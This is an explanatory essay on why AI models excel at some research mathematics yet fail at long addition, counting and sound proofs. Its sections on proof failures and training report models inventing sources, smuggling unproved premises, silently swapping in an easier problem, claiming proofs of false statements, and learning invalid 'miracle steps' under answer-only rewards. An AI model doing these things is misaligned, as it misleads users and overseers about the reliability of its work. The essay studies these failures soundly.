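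A better version of this explanation is that people neglected the right approach. Bloom writes that to find the unit distance counterexample, a mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős always believed, think that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough about towers of number fields to finish the argument. Few people met all these conditions, but the model did. According to Arul Shankar, another of the nine, most of its recorded reasoning went into trying to build a counterexample.

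This version also explains why the early famous successes included so many counterexamples. When nearly everyone believes a false conjecture, most of the effort goes into proving it, and a counterexample that is fairly easy to find can go unnoticed for decades. A model can then find it by searching where others have not, even if it has no special talent for counterexamples.

But in some cases people had not neglected the right approach. Gowers had worked on the Ramsey problem long ago, in what turned out to be the right direction. Other mathematicians had published several proposals for constructing a non-sofic group. In both cases, people were looking for the kind of object that the model found.

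This explanation is also hard to use for prediction. One can count the papers on a problem, but experts don't publish the approaches they dismissed after brief thought. Litt points out that his own field, arithmetic geometry, has so few practitioners that arguably every problem in it lacks attention. If so, neglect can't be used to predict which of its problems a model will solve.

### Known techniques in new places

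*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog, sorts the successes into two categories. Some are counterexamples, such as the one to the Jacobian conjecture, that a model found among many possibilities. The others are new applications of known techniques that experts did not know or did not think of using. According to the essay, none required an extensive new theory.

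The two categories overlap. The essay puts the unit distance result in the second, even though it is a counterexample. Finding the Jacobian counterexample also seems to have needed more than computing power. *Brute intelligence*, a newsletter post by benn, reports Tao as saying that brute force alone could not have found it.

The unit distance proof fits the second category well. Specialists had already used towers of number fields to construct error-correcting codes and dense sphere packings, and the model applied these towers to points in the plane. If models generally succeed this way, they should do best on problems whose solutions combine existing ideas from fields that are rarely connected.

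Erdős problem 1196 fits less well. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as the primes. The problem is about how large the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over all members *a* of such a set can be. In 1966 Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if every member is at least *x*, the sum can exceed 1 only by an amount that vanishes as *x* grows. Before 2026 the best proven upper bound was about 1.399, by Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford. In April 2026 Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, which proved the conjecture.

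*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) explains the method using random chains of divisors. A chain starts at a whole number, and each step divides the current number by one of its factors, chosen at random, until the chain reaches 1. Each number in the chain divides all the earlier ones, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. The probabilities of the chain visiting each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1. Proving the conjecture requires a rule for choosing factors that, with suitable starting numbers, makes the chain visit each *a* with a probability of about 1/(*a* log *a*).

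Much of the earlier work had in effect always divided by the largest prime factor, which takes 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. That rule alone gives a limit of only about 1.78. The new proof instead divides by powers of a prime *p* with probability proportional to log *p*. From 12, it has a 28% chance of dividing by 2, a 28% chance of dividing by 4, and a 44% chance of dividing by 3.

The weights are the values of the von Mangoldt function, which number theorists use all the time, and random chains are a basic tool of probability, so neither ingredient comes from a distant field. In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), his blog post about the paper, Tao calls the technique "very natural" in retrospect, yet experts seem to have missed it since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026), Castelvecchi reports that Lichtman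 compared the technique to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention".

The October result on the zeta function also stays within one field. All the zeros still in question lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. Before October, mathematicians could exclude them only from a thin, narrowing region along each edge. The new proof excludes them from an eighth of the strip on each side. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper introduces a new sieve (a method for estimating how many numbers survive a series of exclusions), and its stated contribution is to make two existing methods compatible. They quote one commentator who saw little originality in it, but also the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said that no one had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also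 proving the Riemann hypothesis.

Calegari's surprise points to a weakness of the explanation. Experts can often say afterwards that a proof combined known techniques, but they could not say beforehand that those techniques would be enough. Most human proofs also combine known techniques. And if broad knowledge were all that mattered, models should solve far more problems than they do. In May, Litt told Castelvecchi he was puzzled that AI systems weren't already making big discoveries, given their superhuman knowledge of mathematics and strong reasoning. They have made some since, but the October model failed to solve nine problems in ten, even though it had the same broad knowledge when working on those as on the ones it solved.

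In his contribution to the unit distance paper, Gowers tries to make "easy with known techniques" more precise. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits to write down and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + *t*, because an expert without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possible series. For the unit distance problem, the first hint is to look for a counterexample. This hint takes only one bit but is worth more, because hardly anyone expected the conjecture to be false. At Gowers's request, Sawin proposed a later hint, which is to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the whole series is fairly short, and much shorter than the one for a celebrated human proof about Erdős's related problem of how few different distances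 *n* points can determine.

One proposed explanation is that models solve the problems that need only a short series of hints. But nobody can measure how many hints a problem needs until someone has solved it.

Proof length would be much easier to measure, but it has already failed to predict what models can do. In May, according to Castelvecchi, models could produce proofs of at most three or four pages. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expected ten-page proofs soon but said hundred-page proofs were beyond the models for now. The proof about the zeta function, which came less than five months later, is 199 pages long.

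### A nose for progress

By August, Gowers had a tentative answer of his own. Models can draw on a great deal of mathematics and work very fast, so they can make many failed attempts. They should do well where the best method is to try many fairly ordinary ideas until one works. People should keep an advantage where lines of argument branch so often, and run so deep, that even a computer must abandon most of them early. Gowers calls the ability to tell which lines are worth pursuing a "nose" for progress.

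He lists eight ways to look for an example and sorts most of them by how much nose they require. Trying standard examples one after another requires little, as does picking an object at random and proving that it probably works. Making a guess, working out why it fails and using that to make a better guess requires more. He suspects that models find so many examples because some of these methods suit them, not because they have a special affinity for examples.

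His evidence that models lack a nose comes mostly from his own conversations with GPT-5.6 Pro. When it could not answer a question, it often responded that it had reduced the problem to a narrower and more precise one. He found this promising until it had happened five times without any obvious progress. DeepMind's formal agent tended to do the same on Erdős problems, moving the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma. Similar observations about two different systems are some evidence for his view, but people who fail to solve a problem also tend to end up with a restatement of it.

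A stronger test would compare problems that need a nose with problems that don't. Gowers proposes giving a carefully designed set of problems to weaker models that have seen little of the mathematical literature, because with the strongest models one can't tell whether an apparently deep idea came from the model or from a paper in its training data. He would be convinced that models had a nose if one produced a proof as surprising to him as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used a method completely unlike anything he had considered and far surpassed all earlier bounds. He expects models to improve quickly and thinks they will probably acquire a nose quite soon. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* criticizes another news site for turning his essay into a verdict that models are poor creative thinkers.

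The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not settle the matter, because Claude did not find it alone. Anthropic had already published an attempt by Claude in August. For the successful proof in November, Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Gowers thinks intuition matters most in choosing an approach, and Alpöge's account suggests that he supplied at least some of it early on and that Claude needed him less later. It is unclear how many unpromising routes Alpöge steered Claude away from.

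There is no such doubt about whether the proof is correct. It came as 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reports that his own computer checks also confirmed a version of only 76,000 lines and the proof's extension to Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. These checks don't establish whether the ideas in the proof are new.

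### Solving problems and building theories

The first three explanations are about which stated problems a model can solve, but many mathematicians work mainly on building theories, sometimes for decades without aiming to prove a particular famous conjecture. Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced the same day that he was joining OpenAI, describes himself as a problem solver. He expects that within a few years people will be unable to compete with AI at solving problems.

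According to the summary of a September podcast, *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), models can combine known techniques and search enormous spaces but are weaker at building theories and identifying the right questions. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* likewise finds no case of an AI developing a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem.

If that is right, AI should have little effect on fields that depend on theory. Litt wrote in May that its impact on arithmetic geometry had been minimal, though he did not expect this to last. By October, OpenAI had released a paper on the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture, a central question in that field. People had already built the theory behind the conjecture, so the model did not have to. A field rich in theory can still contain many stated problems for a model to solve. Theory building and problem solving also overlap, because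 anyone who builds a theory has to solve problems along the way.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked at Harvard and OpenAI, writes in *Math after AI*, on his blog Windows on Theory, that anyone who believes AI is "inherently incapable of posing problems, writing exposition, or building theories" will be disappointed. One reason the successes so far look so one-sided, he argues, is that solving an open problem is the easiest way to verify that a result is both new and interesting, and a straightforward way to convince sceptics. AI companies therefore had good reason to start there, whatever else their models could do.

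Barak gives no example of a theory that an AI has built, so he shows only that the lack of examples is weak evidence of inability. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because hardly anyone who sees a barrier claims it is permanent. The essay on Schneier's blog predicts that AI will become able to do conceptually new mathematics, probably sooner rather than later, and Gowers guesses that models will soon build theories at a high level.

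Problem 1196 gives some idea of how models and mathematicians currently divide the work. The model's proof contained the key step, but Tao notes in his post that it did not quite use the later paper's notation and framework of random chains. Alexeev and colleagues developed that framework and used it, with varying amounts of help from AI, to settle several more conjectures and to give a shorter proof of one that Lichtman had already proved. Lichtman said in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* (2026) that he had suspected since graduate school that these problems belonged together. Tao has begun to sketch a wider theory, in which a whole number is the result of a process that adds or removes prime factors over time.

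The model also contributed a little to the theory. Five of the paper's remarks grew out of GPT's suggestions, including a general inequality that holds for any random chain of this kind and implies the original conjecture. The authors discarded several of its other suggestions.

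## Simple errors and wrong proofs that look right

The explanations so far cover which hard problems models solve, but not two kinds of failure that puzzle users. Models can get simple tasks wrong, such as adding or counting, and they can write proofs that look professional but depend on a false step. Simple errors are easy to catch, and a short program can usually prevent them, but a false step in a research proof can be very hard to find, even for an expert.

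### Adding two long numbers

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six language models add whole numbers: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, the researchers generated 100 pairs of random numbers of that length and asked each model, "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They marked a reply correct if any number in it was right.

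All six models became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most made a noticeable share of errors by 20 digits. Two kinds of mistake account for about 18,000 wrong answers, which is at least a quarter of all the answers the researchers collected. Both are slips in the method children learn at school, and a seven-digit sum is enough to show them:

| | Millions | Hundred thousands | Ten thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
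|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Second number | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Column total | 6 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 |

No column reaches 10, so nothing carries and the answer is 6,459,887. A person adds from right to left and knows whether a column carries before writing the next digit. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to choose the ten-thousands digit before it writes the thousands digit. For most columns, a rough estimate of the total is enough to tell whether to carry, but the thousands column here adds up to 9, just short of a carry. If the model carries anyway, it answers 6,469,887. Bie and colleagues call this a "close carry" error, and they use the same name when a model fails to carry from a column that adds up to exactly 10. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were of this kind.

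GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the numbers. If a model shifts the first number one place to the left, it adds 43,251,620 to 2,134,725 and gets 45,386,345. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum like this one. A random answer would match about once in 50,000 times. Close carries and misalignment together explain 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

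Longer sums are sometimes easier for a model than shorter ones. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. The likely reason is that it splits numbers from the left into three-digit pieces, so that 4325162 becomes 432, 516 and 2, and it seems to make more mistakes when the last piece is short. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 split numbers in the same way, and their misalignments were most often by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models appear to process numbers one digit at a time, and their misalignments were most often by one place. But they also made more misalignment errors overall, so three-digit pieces may help as long as every piece is full.

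Close carry errors look more random. Suppose a model has the same small chance *p* of getting each close carry wrong, whatever happened at the others. Its chance of getting all *n* close carries in a sum right is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns are close carries, so a 75-digit sum has around 15 of them, and an error rate of only 2% on each would make about a quarter of such sums wrong. The errors that Bie and colleagues observed often fit this pattern, though not perfectly. By the same formula, long proofs would be nearly impossible if models got each step wrong independently and never corrected their mistakes. Models have written correct proofs far longer than 75 steps, so they must avoid or correct errors better in those proofs than when they write a sum straight down.

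When Bie and colleagues allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro to run code, it usually wrote a short Python program to do the addition, and its accuracy no longer fell much with length. It still made a few errors because it didn't use the program or miscopied the result. Research agents normally have a command line, so errors in long addition are unlikely to stop them from solving an open problem. Bie and colleagues accept that tools or extra training could probably fix arithmetic. They worry more that nobody can anticipate every weakness of this kind, and that fixing each one after it is discovered will not make a general-purpose system reliable.

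### Do newer models still fail at easy tasks?

All the models in that test date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are already out of date. The evidence on how well newer models calculate without tools is patchy. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models get more than 90% of three-digit multiplications right when they have to answer without writing out any working, but even the leading models can't do five-digit ones. Hardly anyone could do those in their head, so the models are not really failing at something people find easy.

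In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) write that commercial models have become better at arithmetic and often use tools for large calculations, but still make mistakes. They tested only small models, on nearly 17,000 multiplications without tools. One model, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56% right. Its wrong answers were only 1.1% away from the correct ones on average, so a quick estimate would not have exposed most of them. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the right parity (odd or even) 93% of the time, compared with 44% expected from random errors. The model seems to track a digit's parity more reliably than its value. Models from the Llama and Gemma families showed no such pattern. Qwen3.5-0.8B, which is less than half the size of Qwen3.5-2B, was slightly more accurate at 61%.

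There is better evidence that recent models fail at counting. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models a string of identical items, such as the letter *a* repeated with commas in between, and asked how many items there were. They increased the length step by step to find where each model stopped giving the exact number more than half the time. Half of the measured limits were at 50 items or fewer, and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5, which settled 44% of a sample of open OEIS conjectures, had a limit of 317.

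Models have improved much more slowly at counting than at research mathematics. Across the release years in Dai and Fan's study, the median counting limit rose by a factor of 1.6. On FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in a 2025 run, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the newer model's score as 98%.

Reasoning at length doesn't generally help with counting either. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. With it on, the models typically wrote over 200 times as much, but the median change in their counting limit was zero. Dai and Fan's explanation is that written notes help only if the model can connect each note to a place in the text. If the items all look the same, a note such as "forty so far" is little help because it doesn't show which item was the fortieth.

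A program can count any number of items, but the model first has to get the string into the program. When Dai and Fan asked two models to copy the string exactly, both started making mistakes after a few hundred items. An agent whose program reads the string from a file would avoid this problem.

Models' ability to count is uneven but fairly predictable once tested. A model is nearly always right up to its limit and nearly always wrong a little beyond it, and the limit stays roughly the same across repeated tests. But a user would have to test the exact task, because one leading model could count up to 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§).

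### Four ways a research proof goes wrong

Mistakes in a proof are harder to find than mistakes in a sum, which anyone can check with a calculator. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) tried to classify what goes wrong in proofs. They started from the first batch of First Proof, where the mathematicians who set the ten questions described the flaws in two AI systems' answers, and sorted these descriptions into four patterns.

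The most familiar error is the invented source. On a question in algebraic topology, some answers attributed lemmas to Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel that they never published, and one cited a paper that does not exist.

"Premise smuggling" means presenting a claim that needs a proof as if it were common knowledge. An example comes from a question by Martin Hairer about the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability distribution over random fields in three dimensions that comes from quantum field theory. Hairer asked whether adding a fixed smooth function to every field leaves the same set of events with probability zero. It does not. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI sometimes started from the claim that the Φ⁴₃ measure has the same zero-probability events as a simpler distribution, the free field, and reasoned correctly from this claim to the wrong answer. The claim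 is false in three dimensions, but the corresponding claim in two dimensions is true, which makes the error easier to overlook.

A model may also solve a different problem without mentioning the change. Lauren Williams asked for a Markov chain (a process that jumps at random between states) whose share of time in each state is given by certain polynomials. She ruled out chains whose jump probabilities use those polynomials, because the standard Metropolis–Hastings algorithm can build a chain from any such formula. The best AI answers used Metropolis–Hastings anyway. Other answers replaced her polynomials with a related family for which she and two colleagues had already published a solution.

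In the fourth pattern, each part of the argument works but the parts don't fit together. Mohammed Abouzaid asked whether it is always possible to smooth a certain type of surface made of flat faces. The best answers correctly smoothed the surface near each corner, then tried to join the pieces without checking that they were compatible. One answer relied on choosing regions around the edges that do not overlap the regions around the corners, which is impossible because every edge ends at a corner. Abouzaid knew from the start that the argument had a gap, since it never discussed compatibility, but he had to read carefully to find the step that failed.

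The patterns overlap. In an answer to Paul Nelson's question about representation theory, the AI relied on a "standard Howe-vector existence result" that is never true. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee class this as an invented source, but it could equally be a smuggled premise. Nelson already knew that the strategy couldn't succeed, so he found the error by looking for the first claim that was too strong. A mathematician who doesn't know the answer can't check a proof this way.

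To see how common the first two patterns are, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly weak model from 2025, to generate eight proofs for three of the ten questions. None was correct. They could not confirm that any cited source was invented, but all eight proofs depended on at least one smuggled premise. In one, the model called the false claim about the Φ⁴₃ measure "a fundamental result in constructive field theory."

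They also built a tool that searches a proof for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and uses a second model to check whether the sentence hides an unproved claim. All five claims it flagged were indeed unproved, but they came from only four of the eight wrong proofs. In the four it missed, the model that wrote the proofs had typically applied a real theorem where its conditions do not hold, without using any such phrase.

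Eight proofs from one model are too few to establish how often anything happens, and only one person decided which claims counted as smuggled. The paper also overstates when it describes the systems in First Proof as never admitting ignorance. Abouzaid and colleagues report that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote that it could not answer a question about graphs and gave a correct partial result instead. Some answers to Nelson's question included a statement that they solved only an easier version.

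The taxonomy is more useful for judging proposed remedies. Letting models look up the literature, a common suggestion, should reduce the number of invented sources, but it would not stop a model from making a false claim without citing anything. A model can still misuse a real source. For Hairer's question, GPT-5.2 Pro also found a note on his homepage with a very rough sketch of a proof and cited it as if the proof were complete.

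### One false step

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) tests stronger models on more problems. Its current version has 77 research-level problems written by mathematicians, and the models can run code and search the web. The mathematician who wrote each problem marks the proofs without knowing which model produced them. GPT-5.4, the best of the ten models tested, completely solved an estimated 49% of the problems. Newer models have overtaken it, but the mistakes the markers found are still worth knowing about.

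A wrong proof typically contained one false claim, or one added assumption that made the problem much easier, and was otherwise sound. The model often stated the bad step confidently, for instance as a "well-known result". The markers found logical errors in 42% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers. In about 10% of all answers, they saw a misunderstanding so basic that a professional in the field would be unlikely to have it. Schmitt and colleagues found no evidence that the models deliberately hid these mistakes.

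A correct final answer does not rule out a bad proof. More than half of the problems come with follow-up questions that have a definite answer, such as a number. GPT-5.4 scored 75% on these, well above its rate of complete solutions. Across models, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.51. Some of this mismatch may come from the marking, since experts who independently marked the same proof from 0 to 3 gave it the same score only 56% of the time, though they were within one point 90% of the time.

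### When two models agree

A natural way to check a proof is to ask another model. Its agreement is stronger evidence if the two models tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right about 84% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree, and their answer is still right only 70% of the time.

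Schmitt and colleagues saw different models arrive at the same false shortcut and produce parallel arguments, which could give a user a false sense of consensus. Agreement between independent models would be even stronger evidence with proofs, because a proof can go wrong in many ways and two models would seldom make the same error by accident. But the models may share errors because they were trained on much of the same mathematics, or because a shortcut that misleads one model misleads another for the same reason it would mislead a person. In either case, a user should not count their matching arguments as independent evidence.

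Asking one model several times has the same weakness. In Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's small experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered Hairer's yes-or-no question three times and Nelson's twice. It was wrong every time, so a majority vote would have confirmed the wrong answer to both questions. Random guessing would get all five wrong only about 3% of the time.

One can also give the second model the proof and ask it to look for mistakes, but it may accept a flawed proof because the proof looks right. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of AI judges on university-level proofs, reports that the judges systematically rewarded authoritative formatting and a plausible structure in proofs with serious logical flaws. Some proofs in the study had nothing to do with the question, and human experts gave them zero. For example, one model was asked about minimum spanning trees, which are the networks with the smallest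 total edge weight that connect a set of points, and it submitted an argument about a made-up problem called "12Partition".

A second model can still be useful as a critic, though its objections are much more useful than its approval. If it points to a specific false step, a mathematician can check that step, however reliable the model is overall.

### Admitting failure

Hidden errors would do less harm if models admitted when they couldn't solve a problem instead of offering an answer. Schmitt and colleagues found that models almost never did this, even on open problems, although users strongly preferred an admission of failure to a convincing wrong proof. Models in 2025 also tended to go along with false claims. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI in economic theory, cites a test called BrokenMath, in which researchers altered theorems to make them false and asked models to prove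 them. The best model produced a "proof" about 29% of the time.

The best models have since become much better at this. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar test, BrokenArXiv, with conjectures and predictions that recent papers have refuted. One question asks the model to try to prove that there is a finite group of odd order in which exactly 1/17 of all pairs of elements commute. (Two elements commute if combining them in either order gives the same result.) In August 2026, GPT-6 Astra gave 168 answers to questions like this and never claimed to have proved a false statement. It identified the statement as false 77 times and said it couldn't prove it the other 91 times. On a separate test with definite answers, it got 13 wrong and presented all 13 as guesses. GPT-6.1 Sol did equally well in both respects.

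Other leading models are less careful. BrokenArXiv gives three points for saying that the statement is false, two for admitting an inability to prove it, one for proving something else without saying so, and none for claiming to have proved it. A model that always admitted it couldn't prove the statement would score 66.7%. In October, Gemini 4 Argon scored only 39.8%, so it must have claimed to prove the false statement, or an altered version of it, in at least 40% of its answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, scored 58.0%.

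This test is a limited guide to hidden errors. All of its statements are false, so it doesn't measure how often a model gives a bad proof of a true statement. A model could also do well by being too cautious, and a label such as "guess" helps the reader only if the model seldom attaches it to correct answers. Errors still get through, as the faulty proofs in OpenAI's October release show.

Models also differ in how readily they decline to answer. The firm Artificial Analysis tests how often models guess when they do not know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. For example, a model that gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 50%, though only a quarter of the answers it gave are wrong. In Artificial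 Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. The firm's reports from autumn 2026 put Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%, both at maximum effort.

These figures are for factual questions, and the models rank very differently on proofs. Gemini 4 Argon hardly ever guesses at facts but often produces supposed proofs of false statements. Claude Opus 5.5 guesses on half of the factual questions it can't answer, yet it scored 77.8% on BrokenArXiv in October, well above the score for always abstaining. Users therefore can't assume that a model that reliably admits when it can't answer a factual question will also admit when it can't prove a statement.

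### What hidden errors cost

A pocket calculator's uneven ability causes its users almost no trouble because it is predictable. A person who is out of their depth in mathematics usually shows it through vague definitions, odd notation or a wandering argument, and readers have learned to rely on these signs. A model's writing can be just as polished when the task is beyond it, so readers can't tell from the writing whether the model was capable of the task. *Theorist Toolbox* describes the typical failure as "fluent, plausible, and wrong".

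Because wrong proofs can look right, the reader has to check every proof, and most of that work is spent on worthless ones. Suppose a model can solve ten problems out of 100. A mathematician has ten proofs to read if the model abstains on the rest, but 100 if it always offers a proof. The ratio can be worse in practice. DeepMind had to read about 15 of Aletheia's candidate solutions for each one that was meaningfully correct.

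Careful reading does not fully solve the problem either, especially when the model fails most of the time. Suppose the mathematician recognises all ten correct proofs and catches nine in ten of the wrong ones. Nine of the 90 wrong proofs still get through, so almost half of the 19 proofs the mathematician accepts are wrong. If the model had solved 90 of the 100 problems, the same mathematician would accept 91 proofs, and only one would be wrong.

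### How much formal proof helps

If a computer can check a proof, nobody needs to judge it by its appearance. *Theorist Toolbox* recommends verification by something "the prover cannot satisfy by agreement", such as the core of a proof checker. Neither good formatting nor approval from any number of models affects whether Lean accepts a proof.

Lean would block most of the failures in Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's taxonomy. An invented source or an unjustified premise would leave a visible gap in the proof, as the nonexistent lemmas did in DeepMind's search. A model that smooths a surface piece by piece would have to prove that the pieces fit together. Users would no longer need to know in advance whether a problem is within the model's reach, because they could see when an attempt had failed.

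Solving the wrong problem is harder to prevent, because the formal statement may itself differ from the original question. Williams, for example, did not want the jump probabilities in her problem described in terms of her polynomials. This is a condition on how the solution is written, and it would be difficult to express in Lean. A formal version without it would accept the trivial Metropolis–Hastings answer with a valid proof. Other questions in First Proof require a suitable definition or an explanation of an efficient method, and a formal proof can settle only part of such a question.

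Formal proofs are also harder for models to produce. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 91.5% on Dekoninck and colleagues' questions with definite answers but 35.8% on ArXivLean, their test of formal proofs of recent results. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest ArXivLean score in their comparison, 47.2%. The two tests use different problems, so the gap is not a pure measure of the difficulty of Lean. It probably understates that difficulty, because a human reviewer keeps only statements that are reasonable to prove in Lean. Without this selection, models score close to zero.

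With more effort, AI systems can write formal proofs of much harder results, including the Riemann hypothesis. But more than half of the results in OpenAI's October release lacked a complete Lean proof, so mathematicians still have to check those for false steps themselves.

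## How training could produce uneven ability

A language model learns mathematics first by predicting text and then by practising on problems whose answers a program can check. Once trained, it may also write many solutions to a problem and keep the best one. Each of these steps favours some parts of mathematics over others, which could explain some of the unevenness.

### Predicting text

The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a single step of the first stage of training. The model receives a passage with the last word missing and predicts that word. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word slightly more likely.

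Training on mathematical texts gives a model practice at what they contain, such as definitions, notation, standard arguments and finished proofs. Papers seldom record failed approaches, or why the author dropped one question and kept another, so the model gets little practice at those parts of research. A model can also learn where the phrase "by a standard argument" usually appears in a proof without learning when such an argument exists.

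*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) proposes a general version of this explanation, in which AI is uneven because it lacks a training signal for mental functions that shape what people do but are hard to infer from their behaviour. Examples include metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), cognitive flexibility and abductive reasoning (finding the best explanation for something). This fits Gowers's suspicion that models lack a "nose" for which lines of argument to pursue, since a published proof shows only the line that worked. But the proposal is hard to test because, as the paper points out, current benchmarks hardly measure these functions.

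### Rewards that a program can check

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. With a verifiable reward, a program computes the score. For a mathematical problem with a known answer, the usual rule is very simple:

*reward = 1 if the final answer is right, and 0 otherwise.*

Even this rule can go wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a program may reject a correct solution because the model formatted the answer differently.

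In one popular training method, GRPO, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, and the algorithm compares their scores. If all the solutions fail, the scores are equal and, in the basic version, the model learns nothing from that problem. If a model writes eight solutions to each problem and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, fewer than 1% of such problems will produce even one success. This kind of training therefore improves a model most on problems it can already solve sometimes.

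The reward also depends only on the final answer. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of simplifying 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. The method is invalid, but the answer, 1/4, is correct and earns full marks. They studied a small model rewarded only for its final answers and often found "miracle steps", where the model jumped to the correct answer even though its derivation did not lead there.

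To find out how, they made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The right answer was among them for between 33% and 73% of the problems, depending on the test, and for 83% of the problems where the model had used a miracle step. The model had probably memorized some of these answers in the first stage of training, and the reward then reinforced the invalid derivations that ended in them.

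Small models often reach right answers through unsound solutions. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), about 34% of 46,836 solutions with right answers failed automatic checks, mostly because of arithmetic errors and inconsistent intermediate values. Training a model only on the solutions that passed raised its score on a harder test from 45.5% to 51.2%. Training on solutions checked only for a right final answer raised it to about 47%, and training on unchecked solutions lowered it to 41.4%.

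Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, trained a model to solve logic puzzles in steps that a formal prover could check. A solution earned 1 point if the answer was right and the prover verified every step, but only 0.3 points if the answer was right and some step failed. Another language model judged the resulting reasoning significantly sounder than when only right answers were rewarded, and the answers were no less accurate. Because changing the reward made the same model reason more soundly, at least some of the bad reasoning came from rewarding right answers alone.

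### Rewarding whole proofs

A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, but a model can learn to grade it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier, a model that lists a proof's flaws and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's reward depended on how close its score was to an expert's, so it could still earn reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the flaw. The team therefore trained another model to check whether the flaws were real, and included its judgment in the verifier's reward.

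The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model also had to assess its own proofs, and the reward gave 76% of the weight to the quality of the proof and 24% to the accuracy of the self-assessment. Accurate self-assessment was rewarded because the model had tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

The boundary between tasks with and without a verifiable reward can therefore move. The same method might work for other qualities that experts can mark consistently. But it started from proofs that mathematicians had scored by hand, and all the problems came from competitions. The reward did not depend on whether a question was worth asking or whether a proof gave the reader a useful new idea.

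### Search at the time of use

Search helps a trained model solve more problems without changing the model. For the hardest competition problems, Shao and colleagues had their model write 64 proofs and check each one 64 times. The model then wrote eight revisions of each of the 64 best proofs, each based on a different critique from the checks. This process repeated until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

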